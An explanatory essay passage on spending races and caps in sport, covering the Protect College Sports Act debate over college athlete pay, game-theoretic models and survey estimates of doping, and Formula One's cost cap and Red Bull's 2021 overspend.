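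In the House the bill ran into a separate dispute over its cap on the size of the big conferences, which the Senate's text set at 20 members. The Southeastern Conference supports the bill. *Time is running out for the Protect College Sports Act* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that colleges in the Atlantic Coast Conference, such as Clemson and Florida State, say the cap would put them at an unfair disadvantage. Rivals in arms talks also tend to ask for limits that fall hardest on others. In November House leaders published a version that raised the limit to 22 and barred colleges with at least $50 million in media revenue from charging students fees to support sport, according to ABC News' *House to debate slightly tweaked version of Protect College Sports Act* (2026).

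On 4 December the leaders changed course and scheduled a vote on the Senate's text without amendments, because any change would send it back to the Senate with about two weeks left in the session. Republicans could lose only two of their own votes on the motion to bring it up, and 21 of them had signed a letter asking for a different limit on conferences. Conference officials heard that the bill had a 40 to 60 per cent chance, but Saunders (2026), in *The Senate’s PCSA Gets a House Vote Next Week*, put the chance at 10 to 15 per cent. By 7 December the Rules Committee had set a meeting for the 9th. If the bill fails, its supporters must start again in January, when Democrats control both houses, and most Democrats say they would prefer to start again then.

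### Whose money the truce saves

The economist David Berri sees no crisis to solve in *College Sports Does Not Need Protecting!* (2026). Revenues are rising, and fans did not stop watching when colleges began paying players. Like the economists who think colleges spend whatever they can raise, he expects money withheld from players to go to somebody else. On this view, limits on players' pay mainly protect the incomes of coaches and administrators, who complain most loudly that college sport is out of control.

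In an earlier essay for The Sling, Berri compared the 20 best-paid head coaches in the National Football League with the 20 best-paid in college football. Both groups earned an average of about $9 million a year, although the average professional team took in $581 million and the average top college team $100 million. Professional teams give about half their revenue to players. If Duke had done the same with its men's basketball team in 2014–15, each of 15 players would have received about $1.1 million.

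Matt Brown's *The Protect College Sports Act is a bad bill* (2026) cites a Senate report that found coaches' salaries rose by 370 per cent and recruiting costs by 322 per cent between 2005 and 2023, before any college could pay its players directly. Holding down one cost while colleges kept competing seems to have shifted spending to others, as the judges in *Law* expected.

Berri is less convincing on whether a race exists, because GAO found that colleges spend more on sport than it brings in, and that the gap is growing. Berri answers that sport is often less than 5 per cent of a large university's budget and is valuable advertising. That may be true of Oklahoma, but it does little for students at smaller colleges, whose fees help to pay for sport.

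Both sides can be right, because the spending race has two kinds of cost. In one version of the earlier example, the ten colleges competing for a $40 million prize spend money only on players' wages.

| | Full race | Cap of $1m a college |
|---|---|---|
| Colleges keep | $4m | $30m |
| Players receive | $36m | $10m |
| Total | $40m | $40m |

The cap moves $26 million from the players to the colleges. For the colleges this is still a disarmament dilemma, but for everyone together the cap saves nothing. If the colleges had spent the $36 million on bigger stadiums than they needed, the race would have used up steel and labour, and a cap would have freed them for something else. Battleships and nuclear warheads mostly use up resources in this way, and fallout from nuclear tests also harmed people who had no part in the race. Shipyard workers lost wages when the navies stopped building, but the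 ships were of no use to anybody once the rivals' ships were gone.

The same warning applies to the prisoner's dilemma, where the two prisoners would both do better by staying silent but the public would rather they talked. Antitrust law starts from the public's interest, and it assumes that workers should benefit when buyers compete for their labor.

Who gets the savings from a cap also matters, because the cap itself doesn't stop a college from giving them to its coach. Supporters of the Act say it would protect sports that lose money, and point out that colleges have cut more than 100 women's and Olympic-sport teams since 2023. A limit on footballers' pay could then transfer money from footballers to swimmers, which some people would defend. But the bill's guarantees for those sports expire after four years at middling programmes and nine at the largest, and the ban on student fees was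 in the House version that the leaders dropped.

One way to tell a fair truce from a cartel is to ask whether the people it disadvantages agreed to it. The law professor Marc Edelman, interviewed in Defector's *An Antitrust Expert Makes The Comprehensive Case Against The Protect College Sports* (2026), points out that the four largest American professional leagues also limit players' pay and movement. They can do so because they bargained over the limits with players' unions, and courts exempt such bargains from antitrust law. A union can refuse a cap or trade it for a share of revenue. Under the Act, Congress would set the cap and restrict transfers without such bargaining, although current or recent athletes would fill at least a third of the seats on the NCAA's governing boards.

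Supporters can reply that college athletes have no union to bargain with. The bill takes no position on whether they are employees, and some states, such as North Carolina, do not allow public employees to bargain collectively. But players have begun trying to bargain. In November 2026 the University of Tennessee and its men's basketball players shared a hypothetical framework for an agreement. In *When is a CBA not actually a CBA?*, Brown (2026) called the framework good and useful, though not yet a union contract.

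## Doping tests and cost caps: sports with a rule-maker

The NCAA has struggled to bind its members since 1948, but some sports have a rule-maker that nobody can ignore. Most international federations follow the code of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), and an athlete who refuses a test faces a long ban. Formula One teams race under the rules of the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which has limited their spending since 2021. Unlike the naval powers, these bodies don't have to worry about rivals who stay outside the agreement, but they still have to catch cheats. Drugs and hidden spending are harder to spot than a hockey player without the helmet his league requires.

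### The doping game

In *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, Haugen (2004) analysed doping as a game between two athletes. In the basic version, they are equally good and compete for a prize worth a. A drug guarantees victory over a clean rival, and if both take it, each again has an even chance. A doper is caught with probability r and suffers a penalty c, which includes the fine, the ban and the disgrace.

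| | Rival abstains | Rival dopes |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | a/2 | 0 |
| Dope | a − rc | a/2 − rc |

Whatever the rival does, doping raises an athlete's expected winnings by half the prize, a/2. Abstaining is therefore an equilibrium only if the expected penalty, rc (the chance of being caught times the penalty), is at least a/2. For a prize of $1 million, a penalty of $1 million is enough if tests catch half of all dopers. If they catch one in a hundred, the penalty must be $50 million, which is more than most athletes could lose in a career.

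Below that threshold both athletes dope, and testing may do more harm than good. If the chance of being caught is 1 per cent and the penalty is $10 million, each athlete still has an even chance of winning but also faces an expected penalty of $100,000. Both would be better off if nobody tested, and better off still if neither had a reason to dope. Haugen therefore warns that anti-doping work with little effect can leave athletes worse off, but leaves out harm to health and assumes that weak testing deters nobody.

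Some athletes would be ashamed to win by cheating. Eber (2008), in *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered*, added norms of fair play and found they can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose the shame of doping to beat a clean rival is as bad for an athlete as losing $600,000, while doping against another doper brings no shame. With the weak testing above, doping alone is then worth $300,000, less than the $500,000 from a clean contest. An athlete who is at least two-thirds sure that the rival is clean should abstain. Here a sports body can reduce doping by giving athletes better reason to trust each other, even if it catches no more cheats.

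Haugen's basic game also treats the chance of detection as fixed, although the testers choose how hard to look. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016) contrast it with inspection games, in which the testing body is also a player. If nobody doped, the body would waste money on tests, and if it stopped testing, athletes would dope. These models therefore predict that some doping always remains. The testers may also prefer not to find much, since scandals drive away sponsors. In 2020 a French court convicted Lamine Diack, head of the world athletics federation until 2015, over a scheme that let Russian athletes with suspicious results keep competing in return for money.

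### How many athletes dope?

Doping tests miss some athletes who dope. To estimate how many, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues surveyed more than 2,100 athletes at the 2011 world athletics championships in Daegu, South Korea, and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar (*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, 2018). About 93 per cent of the athletes they approached took part.

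Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew, such as a parent. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly broken anti-doping rules in the past 12 months. The tablet recorded a yes or a no, but only the athlete knew which question it answered.

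The researchers could still estimate the overall share who admitted doping. Of every 1,000 athletes, about 329 should get the harmless question, and half of those, about 164, should say yes. In Daegu the share who said yes to either question works out at roughly 457 in every 1,000. Subtracting the 164 leaves 293 yes answers from the 671 athletes who should have got the doping question, or about 44 per cent. The same calculation gives 57 per cent for Doha.

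Some athletes answered so fast that they may simply have kept pressing "yes". Excluding the fastest 30 per cent or more of responses lowers the doping estimates to 30–31 per cent in Daegu and 45–49 per cent in Doha, which Ulrich and colleagues treat as lower bounds. The share of positive tests was 0.5 per cent in Daegu and 3.6 per cent in Doha. The gap overstates how much doping the laboratories missed, because a test detects substances in the body at the time, or their recent traces, while the survey covered a whole year.

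Andrea Petróczi, who had helped design the survey, later challenged its estimates. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) analysed a different question that researchers had tried at the same events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. This method gave doping estimates of 21 per cent in Daegu and 11 per cent in Doha.

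Petróczi and colleagues describe two ways the birthday method could overestimate doping. First, where officials do not record births, people often use 1 January as a birthday, and an athlete who thinks of such a person goes to the harmless question and always says yes. But to explain the whole gap between the methods, more than a fifth of the athletes in Daegu and two fifths in Doha would have had to think of somebody with that birthday, which seems too many. Second, clean athletes may have answered the harmless question when they should have answered the one about doping. If everybody did that, half would say yes, and the estimate would be 50 per cent even if nobody doped. A trial among British club athletes supports this worry. The birthday method put doping there at 55 per cent and the counting method at 13, and it would be odd if club athletes doped more than competitors at the world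 championships.

The counting method has a problem at least as bad. In Doha the researchers also asked about herbal, mineral and vitamin supplements, which athletes have little reason to hide. The birthday method gave an estimate of 70 per cent, close to what other studies of elite athletes have found, but the counting method gave 9 per cent. Petróczi and colleagues themselves report that about 37 per cent of a group of athletes selected for drug tests had listed supplements taken in just the previous three days. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, suggest that athletes lost count because they had to keep a running total in their heads. A model that allows for this fits the answers about as well as one that doesn't, and gives much higher estimates.

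| | Daegu | Doha |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 2 of 440 (0.5%) | 24 of 670 (3.6%) |
| Birthday method, all answers | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Birthday method, without the fastest answers | 30–31% | 45–49% |
| Counting method, Petróczi and colleagues | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting method, allowing for lost counts | At least 36.7% | At least 39.9% |

Blood samples do not depend on athletes' honesty. They suggest that 18 per cent of endurance athletes in Daegu had used blood doping, which raises the number of oxygen-carrying red cells. Petróczi and colleagues note that this is close to their own estimate of 21 per cent. But the blood figure covers only one kind of doping, so the total among those athletes was probably higher.

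The true figure for 2011 therefore remains uncertain, and the rate may have changed since. Most surveys that hide individual answers have produced estimates below 25 per cent, but many covered national or regional athletes, who may have less to gain from doping. A more recent American survey, *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, found no more doping in the sports that the national anti-doping agency considers riskiest than in others. Heavier testing in those sports may explain this, or athletes there may have been less willing to admit doping.

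Even the lowest estimate of doping in Daegu is more than 40 times the share of positive tests. The body that polices doping in athletics accepted in 2017 that the true rate was significantly above the official figures, according to Play the Game's *Study shows at least 30% doping prevalence in 2011 athletic championships* (2017). If 21 per cent of the athletes in Daegu doped, tests there caught about one doper in 47. By Haugen's formula, the penalty would have to be worth about 23 times the prize to deter doping. That multiple is an upper estimate, because testing outside competitions raises the chance of being caught over a year. Testers can also retest stored samples with better methods. The International Olympic Committee caught more than a hundred athletes by retesting samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games, but many had already enjoyed years of success, and a long delay before detection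 weakens any penalty.

If each runner in an eight-lane final has a 21 per cent chance of being a doper, a clean runner has only a 19 per cent chance of facing seven clean rivals. If each runner's chance of being a doper is 44 per cent, that falls to 2 per cent. Athletes who believe either survey estimate have little reason to trust that abstaining is safe.

### Formula One's cost cap

Before 2021 the richest Formula One teams reportedly spent around $400 million a year, several times what the smallest spent. The FIA then capped spending at $145 million a team and lowered the limit over the next two years, though it allowed for inflation and extra races. The FIA's *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026) sets the 2026 limit at $215 million for a season of up to 24 races.

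*What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up* (Barretto, 2026) puts the increase at $80 million, but that comparison ignores the earlier adjustments. In pounds, the currency most teams use, the limit rose roughly 30 per cent, from about £131 million in 2025 to £170 million. Part of the rise comes from costs that the FIA has moved inside the cap (Motor Sport, *What is Formula 1's cost cap*).

The cap covers the cost of designing, building, testing and racing the cars. It has 27 exclusions, including the pay of drivers and the three highest-paid other employees, marketing, property, and flights and hotels for races. Engine makers have a separate cap. Federico Lodi, who runs the system for the FIA, told RacingNews365 that he would have preferred five or six exclusions, but the FIA had to make concessions.

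Each team sends the FIA its annual accounts and a report from its auditor. The team principal, chief executive, finance chief and technical director must each sign a declaration that the accounts are accurate. The FIA can demand documents and emails, hire its own auditors and compare the teams' figures to find anomalies. If a team buys something from a company with the same owner, it must count the purchase at its fair value or the price it paid, whichever is higher. Otherwise a car maker could reduce its team's reported spending by selling it parts for next to nothing.

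A team that exceeds the cap by 2 per cent or more must lose championship points. A team with a smaller breach can admit it and settle without losing points. Until this year the dividing line was 5 per cent, so a team could have planned to overspend by several million pounds and expected to keep its results.

### Red Bull's overspend

In 2021 Red Bull's Max Verstappen beat Lewis Hamilton of Mercedes to the drivers' title on the last lap of the last race. In October 2022 the FIA announced that Red Bull had broken the 2021 cost cap. The team had reported costs of £114.3 million but had wrongly left out or adjusted another £5.6 million, including some catering, travel and employment costs. According to the FIA's *RBR Public Summary ABA / Article 6.32* (2022), the correct total was £1.864 million, or 1.6 per cent, over the limit. If Red Bull had treated a tax credit correctly, the excess would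 have been only £433,000.

The FIA found no evidence of bad faith. It fined Red Bull $7 million, about three times the overspend, and cut the team's aerodynamic testing allowance by 10 per cent for a year. Verstappen kept his title. Motor Sport (2022) reports that Hamilton had said he could have been champion if Mercedes had been able to spend another £300,000 on its car. Nobody can check that, but it shows why a rival might think a fine was not enough. Under the present rules a fine does not count towards the cap, so a rich team can pay it without spending less on its car. The cut in testing was the only part of the penalty that could slow Red Bull down, and the team still won 21 of the 22 races in 2023.

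Teams have mostly complied since then. The FIA cleared all ten teams for 2022 and 2023. Its review of the 2025 accounts took eight months. Formula 1's *FIA confirm Williams’ minor 2025 Cost Cap overspend breach* reports that the FIA cleared nine of the eleven teams. Williams had exceeded the cap by £627,000, or 0.48 per cent, in a dispute over administrative costs, and lost 1.5 per cent of its aerodynamic testing for a year. Alpine had kept to the cap but filed inaccurate accounts.

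These results are much better than doping's, largely because spending leaves records. In Haugen's terms, if a review is almost certain to find an overspend, a penalty only slightly larger than the gain will deter it. But the FIA can find only what its auditors recognise as spending on the car, and it announces its findings long after the title has been awarded.

### Has the cap made racing closer?

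The FIA does not publish what each team spends under the cap, so outsiders can't compare each team's spending with its results. The table instead compares seasons by how many races the most successful team won.

| Season | Races won by the top team | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15 of 21 (71%) | |
| 2020 | 13 of 17 (76%) | |
| 2021 | 11 of 22 (50%) | Cost cap; more testing for weaker teams |
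| 2022 | 17 of 22 (77%) | New car design |
| 2023 | 21 of 22 (95%) | Separate cap for engine makers |
| 2024 | 9 of 24 (38%) | |
| 2025 | 14 of 24 (58%) | |

Formula One's top team won an average of 74 per cent of races in the two seasons before the cost cap and 63 per cent in the five seasons after it began. The difference is small, and the most one-sided season came in the cap's third year. The cap probably had little to do with the close contest of 2021, because teams had to keep much of their 2020 cars. It may have worked slowly, since teams that had spent heavily before 2021 started with better equipment and knowledge. If so, the closer racing of 2024 and 2025 was a delayed effect.

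Other changes could explain the closer competition just as well. Since 2021 the FIA has given teams that finish lower in the championship more wind tunnel time to help them catch up. The 2022 design rules were meant to make it easier for one car to follow another, and results often converge as teams learn new rules and copy the best ideas. New cars and engines arrived in 2026 along with the higher cap, so that season is no better a test of the cap's effect.

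### Where the competition goes instead

Capping some costs makes it more attractive to spend on the others, as colleges found when outside deals grew up around their pay cap. Formula One's cap excludes the pay of drivers and of each team's three highest-paid employees, so a rich owner can offer a driver or a star engineer almost anything. Aston Martin hired the designer Adrian Newey from Red Bull in 2024 for a salary that press reports put at £20 million a year or more, none of which counts towards the cap if he is one of those three. Critics say that the cap falls hardest on ordinary engineers, whose pay does count and so reduces what a team can spend on the car. Lodi replies that teams are free to decide how to divide their money.

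Doping rules have a similar gap, because scientists have to identify a drug before WADA can ban it. Athletes can also take doses too small for tests to detect. The heart drug meldonium was legal in sport until WADA banned it on 1 January 2016. Laboratories found it in about 9 per cent of the athletes they tested at the 2015 European Games. Within months of the ban, more than a hundred athletes had tested positive for it, including the tennis player Maria Sharapova.
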